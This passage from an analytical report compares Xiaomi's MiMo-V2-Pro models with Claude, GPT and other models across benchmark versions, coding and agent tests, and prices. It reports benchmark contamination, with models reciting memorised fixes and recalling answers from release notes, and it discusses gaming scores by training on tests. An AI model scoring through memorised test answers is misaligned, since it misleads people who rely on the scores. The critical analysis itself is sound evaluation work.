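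The June version of GDPval-AA also changed the reference point for its ratings, so that 1000 now stands for the performance of human experts. If the formula for converting ratings into percentages stayed the same, a model as good as the experts would get only 25% on the test that counts most. Part of the fall in all models' scores therefore comes from the choice of scale.

If that were the whole story, all models would have fallen by about the same amount. They didn't, as the scores that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.1 show:

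| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

On version 4.0, MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weights models, two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On version 4.1, it was two points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and fourth among open-weights models, since MiniMax's new M3 also scored 44. Its gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 6 points to 13. A claim that Xiaomi had nearly caught up with OpenAI would have looked reasonable in April but rather weak in June, even though the two models being compared were the same.

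Artificial Analysis made the index harder again in September because the best models had nearly mastered some tests and because it wanted the index to be harder to game. A developer can raise a model's score without making the model more useful by training it on tasks that resemble a public test, or on the test itself. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of the index that depends on private questions or answers, from 20% to 40%, and in version 4.3 it raised the share to 45%.

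The new tests in version 4.2 are much harder than the one it dropped. In AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, a model works on tasks from business projects that run for several weeks and include thousands of files. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents and gets credit only if the answer meets every criterion on a list. The best model did so on 33.2% of the tasks. MiMo-V2-Pro scored 87% in March on GPQA Diamond, the dropped test.

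Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 later in the month. It added harder command-line tasks through Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. In AutomationBench-AA, a model operates simulated business software and scores zero on a task if it takes a single forbidden action, however much of the work it has completed.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped to 26 on this version, while Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 30. On version 4.0, MiMo-V2.5-Pro had led by 54 to 51.7. The private tests may have contributed to the reversal, but Artificial Analysis also changed the difficulty, length and weights of the tests over the same months, so the totals can't show which change was responsible.

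MiMo-V2-Pro dropped out before most of these changes, and Artificial Analysis now marks it as deprecated. More than a third of its March score of 49 came from three tests that Artificial Analysis had removed from the index by September. Under the version 4.0 weights, τ²-Bench Telecom contributed 7.9 points, GPQA Diamond 5.4 and IFBench 4.3, for a total of 17.6. MiMo-V2-Pro scored five points below MiMo-V2.5-Pro on version 4.0, so it would probably have scored below 42 on version 4.1 and below 26 on version 4.3.

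### A lower score and a higher place

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 September. It scored 46, three points lower than MiMo-V2-Pro scored in March, but ranked higher. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first on version 4.3.2 among 114 open-weights models with more than 150 billion parameters. The median score in that group was 18.

Among all models, it was probably seventh, level with Grok 4.7, which came out the same day. In the scores Artificial Analysis had published for version 4.3, six models were above 46: Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with 53, Claude Opus 5 with 51, Claude Fable 5 with 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 47. This again counts each model once, at its best setting. Among developers, Xiaomi and xAI shared fourth place behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

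*罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), went further. Its title claims that Xiaomi's model "slays" Grok 4.7, although the text gives both models 46 points. The article bases its case against Grok on the much lower cost per task of Xiaomi's model. It also says Xiaomi doubled the model's intelligence at an unchanged price. The rise from 26 to 46 is large, but it is 77%, and index points can't be treated as ratios anyway, because the unchanged MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost more than half its points between April and September.

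Version 5.0 of the index followed in October and replaced most of the remaining tests that MiMo-V2-Pro had taken. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, and added tests of programming in open-source projects, scientific work at the command line and expert-level questions. Of the ten tests behind the score of 49, only AA-Omniscience remains, revised and reduced from 6,000 questions to 3,000. CritPt was replaced by a selection of the hardest problems from its second edition.

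On the current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives MiMo-V2.6-Pro 30 points and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash 27, without an overall rank for either. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has probably lost its lead among open-weights models. In November, Artificial Analysis gave 31 points to Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and called it the highest-scoring open-weights model outside China, pending the release of its weights. The words "outside China" suggest that at least one Chinese open-weights model scored 31 or more, which MiMo-V2.6-Pro did not. The one-point gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Inkling 2 Small is again too small to show which is better.

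## Coding tests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

On its main launch page, Xiaomi rates MiMo-V2-Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at coding, but on another page it rates the model only level with the older Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The ratings probably differ because the lower one refers to benchmarks and the higher one to "hands-on experience".

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is based on the judgment of Xiaomi's engineers, who praised MiMo-V2-Pro's system design and planning, elegant code and direct solutions. Programmers care about these qualities, but automatic tests mostly miss them because they check whether code works, not how well it is written. Xiaomi doesn't say how many engineers took part, what tasks they used or whether they knew which model they were judging.

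Xiaomi was more cautious in describing the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which it released in April. It claimed significant improvements in complex software engineering, but captioned the results of its in-house coding benchmark "closing the gap to Opus 4.6", which implies that the new model still trailed Opus 4.6 on that benchmark.

### Repairing real bugs

The best-known coding score for MiMo-V2-Pro comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a written description of a problem that the project's developers have since resolved, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Some hidden tests, which fail on the old code, check that the problem is fixed, and others check that unrelated functions still work. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

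Xiaomi reports 78.0% for MiMo-V2-Pro, against 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2 vs MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) gives 80.0% for GPT-5.2. In tasks, the gaps are small:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks out of 500 | Lead over MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 400 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 398 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, February update | 78.6% | 393 | 3 |
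| MiMo-V2-Pro | 78.0% | 390 | – |

On coding tests, MiMo-V2-Pro is close to Opus 4.6 but doesn't surpass Sonnet 4.6. The earlier scores of Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (76.2%) fit this better than the claim that it surpasses Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 4.6's 14-task lead may not reflect a real difference. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample of similar bugs, a score of 78% is uncertain by about ±3.6 percentage points. The gap between the two models is again less uncertain than either score, but it would be statistically clear only if their outcomes differed on about 50 tasks or fewer. The totals don't show how many tasks they differed on.

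MiMo-V2-Flash's score is a stronger reason to distrust the small gaps. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026) reports 78.6% on SWE-bench Verified for that model, which is about a third the size of MiMo-V2-Pro and eight points behind it on the Intelligence Index. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists only 78.9% for MiMo-V2-Pro's successor. Either Xiaomi made almost no progress in coding across the three models, or the benchmark had stopped measuring it. If 78.0% proved that MiMo-V2-Pro nearly equals Opus 4.6, then 78.6% would prove the same of the much cheaper Flash.

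### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about three weeks before MiMo-V2-Pro came out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains that many of the tests are faulty and that models have seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix similar faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

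In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The other seven tasks have various faults.

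If those 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Opus 4.6 would then be 14 tasks below the maximum and MiMo-V2-Pro 28, and most of the room for telling strong models apart would be gone. But models do solve some of these tasks, which OpenAI took as a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, more than twice the 14-task gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Opus 4.6. On one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

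To look for such memories more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 could change its approach over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much each answer revealed. All three models reproduced parts of tasks or fixes that should not have been available to them. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a fragment of its description, and Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another task word for word.

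OpenAI tested neither Opus 4.6 nor any Xiaomi model. MiMo-V2-Pro's training data probably included some of the answers too, since the projects are public and widely used for training. The resulting advantage is unknown and could be larger or smaller than its rivals', so nobody can adjust its 78.0% score to remove it.

OpenAI stood to gain from retiring a benchmark on which Anthropic scored higher, but much of its evidence concerns its own model, and readers can check the faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems.

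OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Xiaomi did so for the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and its chart shows that model almost level with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. This result makes the claim of near parity more credible for the April model, but buyers can't apply it to MiMo-V2-Pro, the March model.

### Work at the command line

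On Terminal-Bench Hard, MiMo-V2-Pro is only slightly behind Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with seven or eight fewer successes in 132 attempts. Artificial Analysis ran every model itself with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task step by step, so the results don't depend on how well each developer set up its own test.

Here too, MiMo-V2-Pro trails Sonnet 4.6 as well as Opus. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), which republishes the Artificial Analysis results, lists Sonnet 4.6 at 46.2%, the same as Opus 4.6 with reasoning. It lists GPT-5.4, which OpenAI was selling as its best model in March, at 57.6%. GPT-5.4 had 76 successes and MiMo-V2-Pro had 54, a much wider gap than the one between MiMo-V2-Pro and GPT-5.2.

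Strong models' scores can also differ more on this test than on SWE-bench Verified. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 65.9%, from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models of early 2026 were well below what was possible.

A second outside test shows a larger gap. In March, the evaluation company LayerLens ran the models on Terminal-Bench with the Terminus-2 harness. Its *Xiaomi MiMo-V2 Evaluation* reports 58.8% for Opus 4.6 and 42.5% for MiMo-V2-Pro. The smaller MiMo-V2-Flash again scored slightly higher than MiMo-V2-Pro, at 45.0%, and MiMo-V2-Omni, which also handles images and sound, scored 48.8%.

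These results are less precise than they look. LayerLens reports 3,760 correct answers out of 6,400 for Opus 4.6 and 2,720 for MiMo-V2-Pro, but every count it gives for this test is a multiple of 80. The test most likely had 80 tasks, of which Opus 4.6 solved 47 and MiMo-V2-Pro solved 34. A lead of 13 tasks out of 80 is only just statistically significant, and the differences within the MiMo family are too small to mean much.

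The reasoning settings are another problem. GPT-5.4 scored only 45.0%, level with MiMo-V2-Flash, and LayerLens attributes its poor result on a mathematics test to the lack of extended thinking. If LayerLens also ran the terminal tasks without extended thinking, the 45.0% is a poor measure of what GPT-5.4 can do with it. LayerLens doesn't give the setting for Opus 4.6 and didn't test GPT-5.2, so its results are weaker evidence than those of Artificial Analysis.

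### The 86.7 that was probably a search score

The most impressive coding result reported in the press for MiMo-V2-Pro was almost certainly a mistake. VentureBeat, citing Xiaomi's charts, reported a score of 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of 89 command-line tasks. LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) lists the model at 57.1% on that benchmark and 86.7% on DeepSearchQA, which tests whether a model can find and combine information from several sources. VentureBeat probably matched a number in Xiaomi's chart with the wrong benchmark. LLM Stats' *DeepSearchQA* ranks MiMo-V2-Pro third on that test, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

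Other results make 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 very hard to believe. The highest score from any developer in LLM Stats' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* is 77.3%, for GPT-5.3 Codex. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard from 27 April, has GPT-5.5 in first place with 82.0%. A score of 86.7 would have made MiMo-V2-Pro the world's best model at terminal work by a wide margin, and Xiaomi would almost certainly have announced that itself rather than leave it to a reporter. In Xiaomi's own chart, even the model's improved successor was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. The figure of 86.7 should be replaced with 57.1%.

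MiMo-V2-Pro's 57.1% is about six points behind GPT-5.2 or three points ahead of it, depending on which source is used for GPT-5.2's score. Unbiased AI Bench, which copies results from the official leaderboard, lists both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at 62.9%. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 is 62.2%, according to LLM Reference. But Wizwand's *Coding on Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.2 at 54.0% on its highest reasoning setting.

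Differences between harnesses can produce a spread like that. In Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*, a Claude Opus model scores 58% with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, 62.9% with Terminus 2 and 81.8% with ForgeCode. The model is apparently Opus 4.6, since the 62.9% score matches that model's score on the official leaderboard. A developer could get more work done with a weaker model in a better harness than with a stronger model in a worse one.

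In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Most of the model and harness combinations it reran scored higher, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. The older scores therefore understated Opus 4.6's performance, at least in that harness, and its lead over MiMo-V2-Pro may be larger than the roughly six points they show.

### Web pages and large codebases

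In Code Arena, people ask for a web application, compare the work of two models without knowing which is which, and vote for the one they prefer. Eseandre Mordi reports a rating of 1436 for MiMo-V2-Pro, which put Xiaomi sixth among developers, and 1548 for the leading Claude model, which Mordi doesn't identify. If these figures are right, the 112-point gap means that voters would prefer the Claude model about 66% of the time, on the usual Elo scale. The figures are secondhand, and the ratings change as votes come in.

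Programmers on large projects also have reason to be wary of the 1-million-token context window, although VentureBeat suggested that companies could use it to put an entire codebase into a single prompt. On the model card for the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2-Pro's performance on the GraphWalks test falls rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens and reaches zero at 1 million. In GraphWalks, the prompt describes a large network of connected points and the model has to trace the links between them. The test contains no program code, but following links across a long text resembles working out which parts of a program call which others. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.37 and 0.62 out of 1 on the two GraphWalks tasks at 1 million tokens.

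### How near is near parity?

Opus 4.6 is ahead on every coding test for which both models have a score:

| Test | Who tested MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Xiaomi | 78.0% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Xiaomi | 57.1% | 62.9% | 54.0–62.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Artificial Analysis | 40.9% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| SciCode | Artificial Analysis | 42.5% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
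| Terminal-Bench, Terminus-2 | LayerLens | 42.5% | 58.8% | – |

MiMo-V2-Pro solved 97% and 91% as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on the two tests that Xiaomi chose and ran, and between 72% and 89% as many on the three that others ran. Strong models all score close together on SWE-bench Verified, whoever runs it, so this difference doesn't show that Xiaomi inflated its results.

"Approaching Opus 4.6" is a defensible, if loose, description of MiMo-V2-Pro's SWE-bench Verified score, but the outside tests don't support near parity. The claim that it surpasses Sonnet 4.6 has less support, since MiMo-V2-Pro trails that model on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench Hard. Xiaomi's more modest page best matches the evidence, although "the same tier" as GPT-5.2 is a little generous because GPT-5.2 leads by almost ten percentage points on SciCode.

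## Agent tests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

Xiaomi claims that MiMo-V2-Pro approaches Opus 4.6 as an agent, based on the ClawEval benchmark, where MiMo-V2-Pro scored 61.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.3%. On PinchBench, the other agent benchmark that Xiaomi highlights, the gap is only half a point. The gap is much wider on Artificial Analysis's test of office work, where the ratings imply that a judge would prefer Opus 4.6's work about three times out of four.

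### A model tuned for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can sort email, edit files, search the web and run programs. It is a harness for a language model, which generates a tool call for each step, such as a request to open a file. OpenClaw carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

Xiaomi calls MiMo-V2-Pro "the native brain of OpenClaw", but trained it for agent work across a range of harnesses, not only OpenClaw. The company used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples of good work, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

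This kind of training can raise a benchmark score without making the model more capable in general. Each harness has its own tool names, tool-call format and place to store notes. A model trained heavily on these conventions will make fewer faulty calls and waste fewer steps. An equally capable model without that training has to infer them from the instructions and loses points when it gets one wrong. OpenClaw users do benefit from the improvement, but part of it may disappear in a different harness.

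Xiaomi describes both PinchBench and ClawEval as standard benchmarks for OpenClaw, but only PinchBench runs models inside OpenClaw. ClawEval has its own harness, so knowing OpenClaw's conventions helps a model less there.

### ClawEval

Researchers at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong created ClawEval. *Claw-Eval*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, credits OpenClaw, PinchBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and several other projects as sources for the benchmark's tasks. People checked every task.

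Clauday's *Claw-Eval* has 139 tasks across 15 services, including calendars, email, web search and financial analysis. The tasks run in isolated environments so that others can reproduce the results. A model passes a task only if it succeeds in three separate trials (Pass^3). This rewards reliability, since a model with an 85% chance of success in each trial would pass only about 61% of the tasks (0.85³ ≈ 0.61).

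Version 1.1.0 of ClawEval had just added 35 tasks involving images or other media. If the 139 include them, the earlier version had 104 tasks, and every score that Xiaomi published corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 104:

| Model | ClawEval | Tasks out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.3% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 69 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 61.5% | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.9% | 54 |
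| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 52 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.1% | 50 |

Xiaomi therefore almost certainly used the 104-task version. The whole numbers also fit the Pass^3 rule, but a single trial per task would produce them too.

MiMo-V2-Pro passed five fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, too small a difference to show that Opus 4.6 is better. Even if the two models had differed on only those five tasks, two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided one time in 16. "Approaching Opus 4.6" fairly describes this score. But Sonnet 4.6 passed as many tasks as Opus 4.6, so MiMo-V2-Pro was also five tasks behind Anthropic's cheaper model.

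MiMo-V2-Pro's 12-task lead over GPT-5.2 looks more substantial. It would be statistically clear if the two models had different outcomes on about 30 tasks or fewer, but we can't work out that number from the totals. GPT-5.2's score is also suspiciously low. It passed only two more tasks than MiMo-V2-Flash, a small model that scores about ten points lower on the Intelligence Index. Either ClawEval suits Xiaomi's models unusually well or GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting. Xiaomi doesn't report the setting.

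ClawEval has since grown to 300 tasks, so new scores are not comparable with these. In April, *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version for workflows that change over time. Several of ClawEval's creators also worked on this version. A changing set of tasks is harder for a developer to train for than a fixed, public one.

### PinchBench

Kilo Code, which makes coding tools, created PinchBench to help its customers choose among the more than 500 models it offers for OpenClaw agents. The company's coding tool was also one of the five agent frameworks that offered a free week of MiMo-V2-Pro at launch. That partnership gave Kilo Code an interest in the model's success, but there is no sign that this affected the scores, and the benchmark's code is public, so anyone can run it.

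Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks in the first version. Many are short office jobs, such as creating a calendar entry, sorting emails by urgency, writing a 500-word blog post or summarizing a document. One only checks that the agent can respond to a greeting. Three involve OpenClaw's skills, add-ons that give the agent new abilities, and another tests whether the agent remembers information between sessions. Training on OpenClaw would probably help most with these four tasks, which make up about a sixth of the benchmark.

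PinchBench grades some tasks with automatic checks, such as whether the right file exists. Claude Opus grades the quality of others against detailed criteria, and the rest combine both methods. A judge model may score its own family's style higher, so this setup could favor Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 over MiMo-V2-Pro.

Two sets of scores are in circulation. Xiaomi's main launch page gives averages, while Apidog, a maker of software for testing APIs, published higher figures for three of the models:

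| Model | Average, from Xiaomi | Score from Apidog |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 81.2 | – |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 81.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.7 | – |

Apidog's higher figures are probably each model's best run, though Apidog doesn't label them. The PinchBench leaderboard had both averages and best single runs, and OpenClaw Report (2026) notes that the best runs put the models in a different order. Apidog's figures also change the order, moving Sonnet 4.6 from behind MiMo-V2-Pro to first place. None of them is below the model's average, as expected of best runs. GPT-5.2's score is the same in both columns, perhaps because it had only one run.

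The averages are the better guide because a best run depends partly on luck and on how many times someone ran the model. If Apidog's figures are best runs, Sonnet 4.6's best run beat its average by 7.7 points and Opus 4.6's by 4.8.

The half-point gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Opus 4.6 means very little given that variation. Each of the 23 tasks is worth about 4.3 points, so half a point is about a ninth of one task. MiMo-V2-Pro's four-point lead over GPT-5.2 is slightly less than one task.

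PinchBench also separated strong models poorly. In March, OpenClaw Report listed GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and the much older Claude Sonnet 4 at 80.5, just behind Opus 4.6 at 80.8, although GPT-5.4 was about 12 points ahead of Qwen3.5 on the Intelligence Index. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has only 120 billion parameters, ranked first on PinchBench with 84.7. Scoring close to Opus 4.6 on this test was therefore not unusual. *WildClawBench*, a harder set of 60 tasks run inside OpenClaw that includes negotiating meeting times over several emails, reports a best score of 67.2%.

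Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes several faults in the first version of PinchBench. The leaderboard averaged only the tasks a model had completed, so a model that did one easy task perfectly could rank above one that did all 23 well. This might explain some surprising rankings, perhaps including Nemotron's. At least one task was nearly impossible, and grading sometimes started before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. Version 2.0 has 148 tasks and shows how much each model's results vary between runs.

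### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is the most informative of the three tests for comparing MiMo-V2-Pro with its rivals. Artificial Analysis ran all the models itself, in a harness with no special connection to Xiaomi, and reported the reasoning settings of the American models.

The 220 tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025. They span nine sectors and include preparing presentations, analyzing data and editing video. Artificial Analysis gives the model a command line and a web browser through Stirrup, its open-source harness, and the model has to produce finished files. Artificial Analysis doesn't tell the judge model which model made which files.

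The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model will win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The formula predicts a 50% win rate for models with equal ratings and a 91% win rate, or ten wins for every loss, for a model rated 400 points above its opponent. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, the ratio between two ratings has no meaning. MiMo-V2-Pro's rating of 1426 is 89% of Opus 4.6's 1606, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that percentage without changing any prediction.

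Sonnet 4.6 had a rating of 1633, which is 207 points above MiMo-V2-Pro. Its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−207/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.304) ≈ 0.77

so the judge should prefer Sonnet 4.6's work 77% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the gap is 180 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−180/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.355) ≈ 0.74

For GPT-5.2, it is only 36 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−36/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.813) ≈ 0.55

The table adds the other models that Artificial Analysis compared with MiMo-V2-Pro in March:

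| Model | Elo rating | Gap to MiMo-V2-Pro | Expected win rate against MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 1667 | +241 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 1633 | +207 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1606 | +180 | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1462 | +36 | 55% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1426 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 1406 | −20 | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1283 | −143 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1209 | −217 | 22% |

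If MiMo-V2-Pro and Opus 4.6 each did all 220 tasks once, the judge would probably prefer Opus 4.6 on about 162 and MiMo-V2-Pro on about 58, a clear difference. Against GPT-5.2, the split would be about 121 to 99, which two equally good models could easily produce by chance. MiMo-V2-Pro was therefore roughly level with GPT-5.2 on office work, and also with GLM-5. It was well ahead of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, which supports Xiaomi's claim to have built a strong agent model, though it was not close to Opus 4.6.

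This gap looks smaller in the Intelligence Index, which converts the scores to a percentage scale. MiMo-V2-Pro has 46% and Opus 4.6 has 55%, a difference of nine points, even though Opus 4.6 should win almost three times as often as MiMo-V2-Pro.

Apidog's article is even more misleading. It lists GDPval-AA scores of 96.8 for MiMo-V2-Pro and 99.3 for Opus 4.6, which makes the models look almost level. These can't be GDPval-AA results, which are Elo ratings in the thousands. Opus 4.6's 99.3 matches a figure reported elsewhere for the phone-support test τ²-Bench Telecom, so Apidog probably mislabeled the scores.

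### Why Opus 4.6 won so often

Part of Opus 4.6's advantage probably comes from being able to see its work. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that the model often opened its files in an image viewer to check how they looked, then improved them. In one task, it made a color-coded schedule for a video production, while GPT-5.2 made a plain table that left part of the page empty. MiMo-V2-Pro accepts only text, so it can read the code or data behind a slide but can't see that a heading overlaps a picture.

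Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, or roughly 730,000 per task, and took more steps than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Token use alone doesn't explain its rating, since GPT-5.2 used far more tokens and finished 144 points behind.

The judge is another source of uncertainty, because a model may prefer work that resembles its own, and more comparisons by the same judge would not average out that preference. Artificial Analysis now uses a panel of judges for GDPval-AA, and says of a similar test that a panel reduces bias toward any one model family. The current version of GDPval-AA also uses a different reference point for its ratings, so the March figures are not comparable with those on today's leaderboard.

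### Near parity on some tests

The three tests give quite different answers to the question of how close MiMo-V2-Pro came:

| Test | Harness | MiMo-V2-Pro against Opus 4.6 | MiMo-V2-Pro against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawEval | ClawEval's own | 5 tasks behind out of 104 | 12 tasks ahead |
| PinchBench, average | OpenClaw | 0.5 points behind | 4.0 points ahead |
| GDPval-AA | Stirrup | Expected to win 26% of comparisons | Expected to win 45% |

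The results only partly fit the idea that tuning for OpenClaw was the main reason for MiMo-V2-Pro's scores. The model did worst on the test with the least connection to OpenClaw, but its lead over GPT-5.2 was bigger on ClawEval than on PinchBench, the only one of the three tests that runs inside OpenClaw. PinchBench's tasks may have been too easy to produce a large gap, and a low reasoning setting for GPT-5.2 would also explain part of the difference. Running the same tasks in OpenClaw and in an unrelated harness would show how much the tuning helped, but Xiaomi no longer serves the model.

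The scoring methods explain more of the difference between the two benchmarks' results. ClawEval measures whether a model completed a task, so two models that both complete it get the same credit, even if one did a much better job. GDPval-AA compares results to determine which is better, so a model whose work is slightly better every time would win every comparison. Opus 4.6 could therefore be only a little more likely to finish a job and still produce the better document most of the time.

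For pass-or-fail tasks such as sorting email or updating a calendar, the evidence suggests that MiMo-V2-Pro is close to Opus 4.6. The two models were also fairly close on τ²-Bench Telecom, another pass-or-fail test, but the sources disagree on the order. Artificial Analysis measured a small lead for MiMo-V2-Pro, while Apidog lists Opus 4.6 ahead, at 98.0 against 93.5. For reports, slides and spreadsheets that other people will read, the evidence favors Opus 4.6 by a wide margin. Xiaomi's claim about "general agent performance" covers both kinds of work, but ClawEval supports it only for pass-or-fail tasks.

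### Anthropic's distillation accusation

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused Xiaomi of using Claude's outputs as training data without permission, a practice it calls illicit distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Xiaomi saved its users' sessions with MiMo models, often run through OpenClaw, and replayed them to Claude to create training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April. It suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to collect such sessions, because most of the requests began just as the free trial was ending. Anthropic doesn't allege that Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Pro itself on Claude's outputs, but says the data was for future models, which it doesn't name. Anthropic competes with Xiaomi and relies on its own investigation, which outsiders can't check. Xiaomi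 had not formally responded by 24 September, according to Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it firmly opposed distorting the facts and smearing China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026).

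## Prices per token

For inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, MiMo-V2-Pro was cheaper in March 2026 than Claude Opus 4.6 on every type of token, and cheaper than GPT-5.2 on every type except cached input. The saving is largest on output and smallest on cached input, and an agent uses far more cached input than output.

### List prices in March 2026

The MiMo-V2-Pro and Opus 4.6 prices come from Xiaomi's main launch page, and the GPT-5.2 prices from OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*.

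| Price per million tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro, up to 256,000 tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro, above 256,000 tokens | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.75 | $5.00 |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $14.00 | $25.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.175 | $0.50 |
| Cache write | temporarily free | temporarily free | no charge listed | $6.25 |

Cache reads are repeated input taken from the cache, and cache writes are new input stored there. Anthropic charges $6.25 for a cache write instead of the usual input price of $5.

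### Why there is no single ratio

The table below shows how many times as much the American models cost as MiMo-V2-Pro at its lower rate.

| Basis of comparison | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
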